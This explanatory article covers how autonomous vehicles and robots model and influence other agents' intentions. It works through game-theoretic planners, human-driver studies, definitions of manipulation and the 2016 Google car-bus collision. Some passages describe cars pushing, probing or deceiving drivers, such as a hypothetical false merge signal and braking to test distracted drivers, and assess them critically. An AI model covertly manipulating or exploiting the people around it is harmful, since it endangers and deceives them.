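# Modeling Other Agents' Intentions: Coordination, Manipulation and Exploitation

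## Predicting, influencing and manipulating: the basic ideas

Intention modeling is the branch of robotics and artificial intelligence concerned with predicting what other agents want and what they will do next. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a driver, a pedestrian, a poker player or a program that bargains over prices. Self-driving cars rely on such predictions whenever they share a road with people. The predictions are difficult because drivers react to the car, so where a driver will be in three seconds depends partly on what the car does in the meantime. A machine that can predict how people will react can also choose its actions to get a particular reaction, which may be good coordination or something closer to bullying.

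A self-driving car on a ramp has to merge into a busy lane, but the gap beside it is slightly too short. The human driver behind the gap could lengthen it by easing off the accelerator, or hold speed and keep the car out.

### Planning around other drivers, or with them

In the conventional method, predict-then-plan, software first forecasts where each vehicle in the lane will be over the next few seconds, then searches for a path that keeps clear of all of them. If the forecast gap is too short, no such path exists and the car waits. In dense traffic the next gap is too short as well, so the car keeps waiting. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes cars of this kind that never get to merge onto a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops.

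An interaction-aware planner generates candidate maneuvers for the car (wait, edge over, accelerate and merge), predicts how the surrounding drivers would respond to each, and scores the results. The car carries out the first fraction of a second of the best candidate, and the planner starts again with fresh observations. This takes a lot of computing, since every candidate needs its own prediction. *INTERACT* (2026) reduces the computing by grouping candidates according to the intent they express, on the reasoning that a driver responds to the evident attempt to merge and hardly at all to the exact curve the car follows.

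Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, compared the two methods in a traffic simulator. They gave every planner the same prediction model and search method, so only their use of the predictions differed, and varied how cooperative the simulated drivers were. When the car had to move into an occupied lane beside it, the predict-then-plan version completed 37.5% of its merges, and their own interaction-aware planner completed 75%. Three simpler interaction-aware versions fell in between. The samples are small (the paper reports 20 runs per scenario, though these percentages fit 16 better), and the simulated drivers followed a formula.

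### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move through crowds show the same problem more clearly. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named it the freezing robot problem in 2010. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or swerves unnecessarily.

The obvious suspect is uncertainty. A robot that forecasts each pedestrian separately must allow a wider region for each one the further ahead it looks, and the regions soon cover the floor. Many engineers therefore tried to sharpen the forecasts. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains why that cannot be enough. Suppose the robot had exact knowledge of every pedestrian's future path. The cost of its best route would be

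$$J = \min_{f_R} \; c(f_R, z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

where $f_R$ is the robot's path, $z_i$ is the known path of pedestrian $i$, and $c$ adds up the length of the route and penalties for collisions. The floor stays the same size as $n$ grows, so the known paths fill more and more of it and $J$ rises without limit. Uncertainty makes matters worse, because it spreads each pedestrian over a larger area, but removing all of it still leaves a full floor.

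A sparse crowd can cause the same failure if a few people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder. An exact forecast shows no gap between them, so the robot takes a detour, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, Trautman's robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

In this argument, "perfect prediction" means only perfect knowledge of paths that the planner treats as fixed whatever the robot does. The robot was missing conditional predictions, such as that the walkers would part if it came closer. People get through crowds by what Trautman calls joint collision avoidance, in which each person adjusts a little to make room for the others.

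Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs among lunchtime patrons in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square meter, his best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. He warned that the crudest way of adding cooperation, assuming that everybody gives way to whatever path the robot picks, would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. His own model treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. When somebody fails to make room, the observations outweigh the expectation and the robot goes around them.

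Results from simulated driving are less clear-cut. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested planners that already combined prediction and planning, once with their usual forecasts, once with the true future motion of other road users and once with no forecasts. The true futures did not improve the driving. In one scene, a planner hit a pedestrian when given the pedestrian's real path but avoided the collision when using its own inaccurate forecast. The planners made poor use of the forecasts, and many never generated the lane change that the situation called for. This diagnosis differs from Trautman's, though the result seems to support him. A rule-based planner that considered more maneuvers beat them while using forecasts mainly to check for collisions. A planner has to consider merging before a model of the driver behind the gap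 can help it. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, added a model of mutual reactions to the rule-based planner and reported an 11% improvement over the best existing planners in highly interactive lane changes.

### Rewards, best responses and beliefs

To compute how that driver will react, the car needs a model of what the driver wants. The usual model is a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes for an agent and that the agent supposedly tries to maximize. In notation close to Dragan's, the human driver's reward is

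$$R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

where $x$ is the present situation (positions, speeds, lane markings), $u_R$ is the robot car's sequence of actions and $u_H$ the human's. The car has a reward $R_R$ of its own over the same three things. A best response is the action that earns an agent the most, given what the other agent does:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

("arg max" means "the choice that makes this largest"). In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one agent commits to an action and the other then makes its best response. If the car leads, it picks the action that turns out best for it once the driver has responded:

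$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R(x, u_R, u_H^*(u_R))$$

Some invented rewards for the merge show how this works.

| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car moves over | car 5, driver −1 | car −100, driver −100 |
| Car waits | car 0, driver −1 | car 0, driver 0 |

If the car moves over, the driver's best response is to brake, which gives the driver −1 instead of −100. If the car waits, the driver holds speed. The car gets 5 from moving over and 0 from waiting, so it moves over.

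Dragan defends this simplification on the grounds that the full game, in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning, is too hard to compute, can have many solutions, and poorly describes how people make everyday decisions. But the simplification produces a planner that expects people to get out of its way. With the rewards in the table, moving over is better than waiting only if the chance that the driver fails to brake is below 1 in 21, or about 5%, and a pure leader-follower calculation sets that chance to zero. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, shows a car that calls off the merge when it senses that the driver is distracted. The same problem appeared in the simulations by Mustafa and colleagues. On an entry ramp, the three simpler interaction-aware planners overestimated how readily others would yield and collided in 15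 to 25% of runs, compared with 10% for predict-then-plan. Their full planner had no collisions, but each planner was run only 20 times, so the difference between it and predict-then-plan is two crashes.

Their full planner did better because it kept several possible reactions in play and updated their odds. A belief is a probability distribution over what another agent wants or will do. If $\theta$ stands for the kind of driver behind the gap, the car updates its belief $b$ after seeing the driver act:

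$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta)$$

Suppose the car initially gives equal probability to the other driver being considerate or stubborn. When a car edges over, considerate drivers ease off 80% of the time and stubborn ones 20%. If the car edges over and the driver eases off, the probability that the driver is considerate rises from 50% to 80%. If the car had not edged over, both kinds of driver would have held their speed and the probability would have stayed at 50%. Edging over is thus partly a way to find out what kind of driver the other is, and human drivers do it all the time. Distelzweig and colleagues use a related check in their best-response planner. When a driver's observed motion fits the plain forecast better than the model of mutual reactions, the planner shifts back toward cautious predict-then-plan behavior.

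Researchers can't observe a driver's reward function directly, so they estimate it from recorded driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the behavior. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and finds behavior that scores well. Sadigh's version writes the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the lane edge and to other cars. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the recorded drives likely choices, assuming that people pick a course of action with probability proportional to $\exp(R_H)$, which makes better options more likely but allows for mistakes. The answer is never unique because, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, several reward functions can lead to the same best behavior. A driver who brakes early for merging cars may be courteous or may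 only want to avoid damage to their own car, and it may be impossible to tell which from the recordings. The assumed relationship between rewards and behavior can also be wrong, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far real behavior can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred rewards become faulty.

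### When influence becomes manipulation

A car that edges over to make a driver brake is influencing the driver. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change someone's behavior if the change raises the reward it receives in training. One test is to draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. The merging car has such a path, because when it edges over, the driver brakes, which opens the gap and earns the car its reward.

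Intent requires more than an incentive, because a system may never act on an incentive it has. Carroll and colleagues count a behavior as intended if the system can be understood as planning how that behavior affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One sign of intent is that the system would act differently if its actions influenced people differently. The leader-follower car shows this sign, since it stays on the ramp when the driver is not going to respond. A predict-then-plan car that drifts toward the line and startles a driver into braking has the same effect without intending it.

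Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do or think. A turn signal and a slow drift toward the line are about as open as influence gets, but the driver may still not realize that a computer is driving the other car, or that it would pull back if they held their speed. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance should count. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion, in which the person notices the influence and assents to it, and from coercion, in which the person notices it but does not assent. A pushy merge can be objectionable without being manipulative, and the one in the table is close to coercion because once the car has moved over, the driver has only one acceptable option left.

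On one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person who would have been better off without it. By that standard, the driver who loses a second to the merge is harmed very slightly. But if the merging car would otherwise have stopped at the end of the ramp and pulled out slowly into fast traffic, the early nudge may have spared the driver some hard braking. If a heavy truck were close behind the driver, the same nudge could be dangerous.

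The ordinary nudge, then, involves incentive and intent, but little that is covert and usually little harm, and few people would call it manipulation. Suppose instead that the car signals a merge it has no plan to make, so that the driver slows and a second car from the same company can slip in ahead. The driver brakes in the same way, but the case for calling it manipulation is much stronger. Carroll and colleagues argue against the stricter view that all intentional influence is manipulative, since software that orders math exercises so that students learn more would then count as manipulative.

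Researchers still disagree about how much weight each criterion deserves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, bases its definition of manipulation on covertness, meaning that the system steers a user toward an objective hidden from that user. This definition covers the false signal but not the open nudge. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely.

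### Exploitation in both directions

Exploitation means gaining at another agent's expense by relying on a known pattern in its behavior. It doesn't require deception, and the pattern may be sensible. For example, drivers brake when a car moves into their path. A self-driving car could exploit this at every ramp by squeezing into short gaps when a longer one was coming, saving its passengers time by delaying the drivers who brake.

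Drivers can do the same to the car. Once they learn that it always stops for an obstacle, they can speed up to close the gap or cut in front of it at little risk. The driver is then the leader, and the car's best response in the table is to wait. If both sides try to commit first, they are playing the game of chicken.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar pattern online, where people adapt to a deployed system to get a better result from it. They give this as one reason platforms keep their recommendation algorithms secret. A designer can respond by having the system predict how people will try to game it. But such a system contains a model of how people react to its choices, and Carroll and colleagues warn that it may end up manipulating people.

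## A planner that gets human drivers to give way

The merge in the table above gave each driver two actions and an invented reward for every outcome. On a real road, both drivers steer and accelerate continuously, and their rewards aren't given in advance. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a leader-follower planner for these conditions and tested it with people in a driving simulator. Researchers who work on cars that influence drivers still build on the planner or criticize it.

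### From a driver's reward to the car's plan

The planner needs a model of how the two cars move. If $x^t$ holds the positions, headings and speeds of both cars at time step $t$, then

$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

where $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the robot's and the human's steering and acceleration, as before. The function $f$ is simple physics. The robot controls only $u_R$, but the next state depends on both drivers.

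Sadigh and colleagues built the human's reward function from five weighted features: distance from the road edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and clearance from the other car. The clearance penalty extends further in front of and behind the other car than to its sides. They estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning from one person's simulated drives among automated cars on fixed routes, and used those weights to model every human driver.

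A driver cannot see the robot's plan, so the planner has to make an assumption about what the driver expects the robot to do. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the driver predicts the robot's actions correctly over a short enough time horizon. The modeled driver takes those actions $u_R$ as given and makes the best response $u_H^*(x, u_R)$. The driver adapts to the robot but never tries to influence it, so the model would describe an adversary poorly. The robot chooses the $u_R$ that maximizes its own reward $R_R(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R))$ over the same horizon, and replans after each step.

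Trying every possible $u_R$ would take far too long. The planner starts from one candidate plan and works out which small changes would raise the reward. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

The last term is the robot's direct gain from changing its own motion, and the product before it is the gain from the human's reaction. The derivative $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, the change in the human's response per unit change in the robot's plan, is hard to compute because $u_H^*$ is the solution to an optimization problem and has no formula to differentiate.

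Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the best response the human's reward is at a peak, so its slope is zero:

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial u_H}\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big) = 0$$

This stays true when the robot alters its plan, since the human then moves to a new peak. Differentiating both sides with respect to $u_R$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

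The planner can compute everything on the right from the learned reward function.

An example with one number per driver shows what the formula does. A human drives behind the robot at speed $h$, would like to go 10 meters per second, and also prefers to match the robot's speed $r$:

$$R_H = -(h-10)^2 - c\,(h-r)^2$$

The constant $c$ measures how much the human cares about the car ahead. Setting the slope to zero gives $h^* = (10 + cr)/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, when the robot slows to 6, the human slows to 8. The second derivatives are $-2-2c$ and $2c$, so the formula gives a response of $c/(1+c)$. When $c = 1$, the human therefore slows by half a meter per second for each meter per second the robot slows.

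Now suppose the robot's reward is $R_R = -(h-8)^2 - \tfrac14(r-10)^2$, which is highest when the human drives at 8 and the robot at 10. Both cars start at 10. The direct term is zero there because the robot is already at its preferred speed. The term for the robot's influence on the human is $-4 \times \tfrac12 = -2$, so slowing down raises the robot's reward. A predict-then-plan car assumes the human won't respond to it, so it stays at 10. The interaction-aware car slows until the two terms cancel, at $r = 8$ and $h = 9$.

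If the human is looking at a phone, the true $c$ may be 0. The robot slows to 8 as planned, the human continues at 10, and the gap between them shrinks by two meters every second. The robot's reward is $-5$, compared with $-4$ if it had kept its speed unchanged. Replanning doesn't fix this, because each new plan starts from the correct positions but uses the same wrong $c$. The robot would also need to revise its estimate of $c$.

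The nested calculation is also slow. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) found that planning with it took roughly four times as long as planning with a naive prediction, and proposed switching during the drive between models of the human that need more or less computation.

### Merging ahead, blocking lanes and backing up

Sadigh and colleagues compared two versions of the robot's reward. The first rewarded speed and penalized collisions. The second also rewarded the robot for having a particular effect on the human, and they tested it in three situations.

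On a highway, with the two cars in neighboring lanes, the robot's penalty grew with the square of the human's speed. The robot moved in front of the human, who had to brake. In another scene, the robot drove ahead of the human in the same lane, and its reward depended on how far left or right the human went. It straddled two lanes, which left the human the third. At an intersection, the robot's reward was higher if the human crossed first, and it backed up slightly. Dragan points out that backing up makes it safer for the other driver to go and so works as a signal, although the reward function had no term for signaling. Nobody programmed these maneuvers. The robot also merged ahead of the human when its only added goal was to get somewhere sooner.

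Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove against both versions, using a steering wheel and pedals and watching the road from above on a screen. In the highway scene, their squared speed was significantly lower when the robot was trying to slow them ($F(1,160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$). They moved further left or right depending on which side the robot's reward favored ($F(2,227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$). At the intersection, significantly more of them went first when the robot backed up ($\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$). Their responses went in the predicted direction but did not match those of the model's ideal driver.

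These effects were strong, but the experiment was small. The two robots were rewarded for different things, so comparing them shows that the planner can push people in a chosen direction. It doesn't show how much of that effect the planner could have achieved with a cruder model of the driver. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, later reported that the planner was more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. Each scene involved a single human driver. With several, it isn't obvious how to formulate the problem, since the humans also react to one another. The experiment also did not follow people over many encounters, and this kind of influence tends to fade as encounters repeat.

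The highway scene clearly meets the test for intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed, because the reward function includes the human's speed. Whether the maneuver is objectionable depends on the reason for slowing the driver down. The same maneuver could keep a driver away from a crash ahead or make room for a robotaxi that is running late.

### Nudging a driver to see what happens

A planner with one fixed reward function for all drivers will misjudge many of them. Some never brake for a merging car, and even a considerate driver may be distracted. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* therefore adds a belief $b(\theta)$ over a few kinds of driver, updated from their actions in the way described earlier, and gives the robot an incentive to sharpen it:

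$$R_R^{\text{new}} = R_R + \lambda\,\big(H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log b(\theta)$ is the entropy of the robot's belief, which is highest when the robot thinks all types of driver are equally likely and zero when it is certain of the type. $\lambda$ sets how much time or comfort the robot will give up to learn about the driver.

In the earlier example of considerate and stubborn drivers, edging over lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, whichever way the driver reacts, while staying in the lane leaves it at 1 bit. With a large enough $\lambda$, the 0.28-bit reduction outweighs the small penalty for edging over.

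The researchers gave the robot two models of a human driver, one attentive and one distracted. The distracted model put less weight on avoiding collisions. To tell which model fit, the robot probed the driver by nudging into the human's lane, braking lightly in front of the human or creeping into an intersection. Attentive drivers reacted, while distracted ones mostly didn't. In a study with eight participants aged 21 to 26, the distracted drivers played a phone game as they drove. On average, the robot put the probability that a driver was attentive at 0.66 for people watching the road and 0.34 for people playing the game. These averages combine runs in which the robot probed with runs in which it only watched, and its estimates were significantly more accurate when it probed.

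An estimate of 0.66 is still far from certain, and a wrong guess can cause a crash. The researchers found that a reward that only traded safety against progress was not enough, because the robot sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car or even hit it. Braking in front of drivers to test whether they are looking is most dangerous with the distracted drivers the test is meant to detect.

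Probing can also help the other driver. In one simulation, the robot had to find out whether the driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane, so it slowed and drifted away to make room. A driver who wanted to merge would take the opening, revealing their intention. The merge finished sooner than when the robot only watched, even though the robot's reward included nothing for helping.

### How much the other driver should count

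In the small example, the human ends up at 9 instead of 10 and gets nothing in return. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection in general terms. Dragan, who helped design the original planner, is a co-author. A selfish reward function did little damage while cars stayed out of everyone's way. Once a car can predict who will brake for it, the same reward function leads it to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first.

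Their remedy is a courtesy term. They work with costs, which the car minimizes, instead of rewards:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

$C_R^{\text{self}}$ is the ordinary selfish cost, $C_H$ is the human's cost given what the robot does, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the human could have had in some alternative situation. The robot is penalized for making the human worse off than in the alternative, but because of the "max", it gets no bonus for making the human better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

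In the example, the human's cost is $(h-10)^2 + (h-r)^2$. This is 2 when the selfish robot drives at 8, and would be 0 if the robot didn't interfere. With $\lambda_c = 1$, the robot slows only to 9. It still slows the human, but only to 9.5, and the human's cost falls to 0.5.

The result depends on which alternative the robot's behavior is compared with. Sun and colleagues consider three: the robot is absent, it does everything it can to help the human, or it carries on as it was. When a human is waiting to turn right and the robot approaches from the left, comparing with an absent or perfectly helpful robot makes the robot slow down and let the human turn. If the comparison is with carrying on, the robot goes first, because the human would have had to wait anyway. Both behaviors count as courteous under the definition, so an engineer who chooses the alternative is also deciding who should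 go first.

In the simulated lane changes, raising $\lambda_c$ made the robot leave a larger gap when it merged ahead of the human, and made it merge behind when the human was going slightly faster. A selfish robot turning left forced an oncoming driver to brake, while a courteous one waited in the intersection. The only data from human drivers came from recordings of highway traffic, and adding the courtesy term brought predicted paths significantly closer to the recorded ones. People apparently drive as though other drivers' inconvenience matters at least a little to them. Engineers could set $\lambda_c$ to the human level or higher, and Sun and colleagues suggest setting it higher when the car has no passengers.

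Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, did test the idea on people. Their robot maximizes a weighted average of the two rewards,

$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1-\alpha) R_H$$

where $\alpha$ is a selfishness factor, 1 for a car that ignores the human's goals and 0 for one that cares about nothing else. The planner chooses actions for both cars and predicts that the human will follow their half of the joint plan. Bansal and colleagues argue that in an ordinary merge, where the robot's reward depends on its own position and on avoiding collisions, the planner of Sadigh and colleagues reduces to $\alpha = 1$.

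Twenty-one people took part in a task in which two cars start side by side and each has to move into the other's lane before the road ends after 100 or 200 meters. Participants steered with a keyboard and did not know that software drove the other car. Across 325 recorded trials with six values of $\alpha$, the humans merged fastest at 0.6, and significantly faster than with the fully selfish car ($p < 0.05$). Their reward peaked at 0.4, where it was higher than with a car that deferred to them completely. The robot car also merged faster with balanced weights.

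This weakens the objection for one kind of merge. The two cars had to swap places and could easily block each other, so both benefited from consideration. In the highway scene, where one car simply cuts in, the human has little to gain, and the courtesy term does leave the robot worse off. The experiment also used $\alpha = 1$ as a substitute for the original planner, so it is not a direct comparison with that planner.

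Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how much weight people give to others' outcomes as an angle $\varphi$, with utility

$$U = \cos\varphi\; r_{\text{self}} + \sin\varphi\; r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° a person cares only about their own outcome, at 45° about both equally, and at 90° only about the other's. Bansal's $\alpha = 0.6$ corresponds to about 34°. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues applied the measure to self-driving cars in 2019, and Schwarting's MIT thesis, *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments*, uses it to predict human behavior better. The robot estimates the angle of each driver it meets. This answers the complaint that the robot treats all people as equally selfish, but it doesn't settle how the robot should treat them. A car that recognizes considerate drivers can cooperate with them or single them out to cut in front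 of. Which it does depends only on its own reward function, so a courtesy term becomes more necessary as the car gets better at measuring other people's generosity.

### Planners built to persuade

Recent planners are more openly designed to change people's minds. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) models drivers at an intersection who have not settled in advance who will lead. A follower prepares for the worst the other car might do, which amounts to yielding, while a leader goes, assuming the other driver will yield. Both drivers may try to lead at once. Each watches the other, updates a belief about which role the other has taken, and tends to switch to the opposite role.

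If the robot drives like a leader for the first part of its plan, the human believes more strongly that it is a leader and is more likely to become a follower. The planner divides the future at the moment when the human might switch roles. The human has two possible roles before that moment and two after, so the planner considers four branches. It chooses the motion with the highest expected reward across these branches, but only from motions for which the probability that the cars stay at least one and a half car lengths apart is above a set limit. In the simulated test, the first car to reach a line 6.5 meters before the point where their paths crossed had right of way, and the robot could save time by persuading the human to let it get there first.

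"Persuasive" is a generous word for this under Carroll and colleagues' definition of persuasion, because a driver who yields to a car that looks as if it won't stop may have assented to very little. The safety limit means that the robot doesn't have to bluff dangerously, but He and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Their robot also assumes, every time it replans, that the human starts out evenly divided about its role, so it makes the same prediction for a driver who has already watched it hesitate twice as for one who has just arrived.

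Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, combine persuasion with probing. Their robot keeps a two-level belief about what the driver intends (to yield, merge aggressively or just cruise) and how the driver might carry it out, for example by easing off gradually or braking hard. When several intentions look equally likely, the robot moves in a way that should help tell them apart, as in the earlier work on attention. A further term pulls the robot's motion toward patterns that the designers have marked as safe and cooperative, in the hope that the human will respond in kind, but the term does not model the human's response.

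A cap on risk is the addition most relevant to the crashes in the earlier probing experiments. For each possible behavior, the robot simulates a set of futures, averages the penalty over the worst fraction of them, and rejects actions if this average exceeds a threshold. An average over all the futures could hide a rare collision among many smooth merges. In simulated merges and intersections without signals, the planner succeeded more often and finished sooner than existing methods. Chakravarty and colleagues say the cap keeps the probing within what humans will tolerate, but the designers set the threshold in advance, and no human drivers took part in the tests.

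### What drivers made of it

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) reviewed how interaction-aware planners are evaluated. They found that researchers usually test the planners against simulated drivers or, when people take part, report little beyond who went first. They then ran a more thorough test on a lightly modified version of Sadigh's planner.

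Twenty people, in ten pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove toward a merge from the highway or the ramp. The researchers told them they would meet only each other, but the planner controlled the other car in half of each person's 40 recorded trials, and that car had its own color. Participants pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, and the headset recorded where they looked.

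The planner did fairly well by the usual measures. When the participant was on the highway, who went first did not depend significantly on whether a person or the planner drove the other car. When the participant was on the ramp, there was a slight difference ($p = 0.024$). There were 11 collisions with the planner and 3 between humans, or about 3% and 1% of trials. This difference was not statistically significant, but with a gap that large in so small a study, the result does not show that the planner is as safe as a human driver.

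The drivers' experience differed more. They spent significantly longer looking at the planner's car, from either lane, which Scarì and colleagues take as a sign of extra mental effort. They also reported feeling safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colors behaved differently. Several described the automated ones as aggressive, reckless or hard to read, and one wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

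It is unclear how far this counts against influence itself. The study compared the planner with human drivers, and a cautious predict-then-plan car might have annoyed people just as much. The researchers had to retune the planner's reward weights for their simulator, and one participant complained of cars that skidded and crashed, which sounds more like poor control than pushiness. The headsets showed no mirrors, most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology, and the questions about color may have prompted people to remember differences.

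The participants' reactions matter for the planner's assumptions as well as for its popularity. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, seven became more cautious, and one of them said they let the automated cars go ahead. Under the planner's reward function this is a success, because drivers who think the car is reckless give way to it. Five instead took the initiative, speeding up to merge in front of the automated car or overtaking it before it could do anything odd. The planner used a single model of how people respond, but within 40 trials its behavior had produced two opposite responses.

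## The car that expected a bus to yield

The planners in the previous section were tested with people only in simulators, where misjudging a driver had no consequences. On 14 February 2016, the same kind of misjudgment caused a collision on a public road in Mountain View, California. A self-driving Lexus that Google was testing moved into the path of a city bus because its software predicted that the bus would let it in.

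### Sandbags by the curb

The car was preparing to turn right. Google had recently changed its software so that the cars would hug the curb before a right turn, as people do on wide streets, instead of staying in the middle of the lane. Sandbags near the curb blocked the way, so the car had to move back to the left to get around them.

The car was moving at 2 mph when its left front struck the right side of the bus, which was going 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. The Associated Press reported the crash in *DMV* (2016), based on the accident report that Google filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Google, the software had predicted that the bus would yield when the car pulled out. The test driver, who was there to take over if something went wrong, had assumed the same.

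The software change helped cause the situation. A car in the middle of its lane rarely has to work out who goes first with the traffic behind it. But when the car keeps close to the curb in a wide lane, a bus can come up alongside, and each driver can reasonably think the other will wait.

Google accepted some responsibility, since there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. It also compared the crash to the misunderstandings that human drivers have every day. The test driver's mistake supports that comparison, but it also shows that a human supervisor who shares the software's expectations won't catch the errors that follow from them.

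Google then adjusted the software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than smaller ones. This was sensible, but it only changes the car's initial prediction for a type of vehicle, before the car has observed how a particular one behaves. It doesn't help the car predict when the driver of a small hatchback will refuse to give way.

The speeds suggest that a wrong first prediction was not enough to cause this crash. With moderate braking, a car moving at 2 mph stops within about 15 centimeters. The car hit the side of the bus, so the front of the bus had probably already passed the front of the car when they touched. Until almost the last moment, therefore, the car could have avoided the collision by stopping. To do so, it had to revise its prediction when the bus kept coming.

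### Losing confidence in a model

A method for giving up predictions quickly appeared two years later. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed it for a small quadcopter that shares a room with a person on foot. The quadcopter assumes that the person chooses an action $u_H$ in situation $x_H$ with probability

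$$P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x_H, u_H)}}{\sum_{u} e^{\beta Q(x_H, u)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the value of an action to the person, counting both its immediate reward and the best reward that can follow. For somebody walking to a known spot, $Q$ is minus the total distance they walk if they take this step and then the shortest route. $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favors better actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the best one.

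Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence, because behavior that looks irrational often has a reason that the robot can't see. A person who swerves around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks pointless to a quadcopter whose model doesn't include the spill. The quadcopter doesn't have to determine whether the person is irrational or its model is incomplete, because in either case its forecasts of where the person will go next have become less reliable.

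The robot therefore keeps a belief over several values of $\beta$ and updates it after each action it observes, just as the merging car updated its belief about the driver behind the gap.

This example applies the method to the bus, using invented numbers. Suppose that, once the car starts to pull out, yielding has a value of 1 to the bus driver and not yielding has a value of 0. The car assigns a probability of 0.9 to $\beta = 5$, meaning that its model describes the driver well, and 0.1 to $\beta = 0$, meaning that the model is useless.

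If $\beta = 5$, the driver yields with probability $e^5/(e^5+1) \approx 0.993$. If $\beta = 0$, the probability is 0.5. The car's overall estimate is $0.9 \times 0.993 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.94$.

Now the car observes that the bus has not slowed. This had a probability of about 0.0067 under $\beta = 5$ and 0.5 under $\beta = 0$, so the new weight on $\beta = 5$ is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0067}{0.9 \times 0.0067 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.11$$

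and the chance of yielding falls to $0.11 \times 0.993 + 0.89 \times 0.5 \approx 0.55$.

| | Weight on β = 5 | Weight on β = 0 | Chance that the bus yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| After one failure to slow | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| After two | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

A single observation has this much effect because the confident model made a definite prediction. If the car had used $\beta = 2$ instead of 5, the same failure to slow would have left a weight of 0.68 on that model and a 76% chance of yielding. With the rewards in the first section's merge table, moving over was worthwhile only if the other driver would brake at least 95% of the time, so even the initial 94% is slightly too low, and 55% is far too low.

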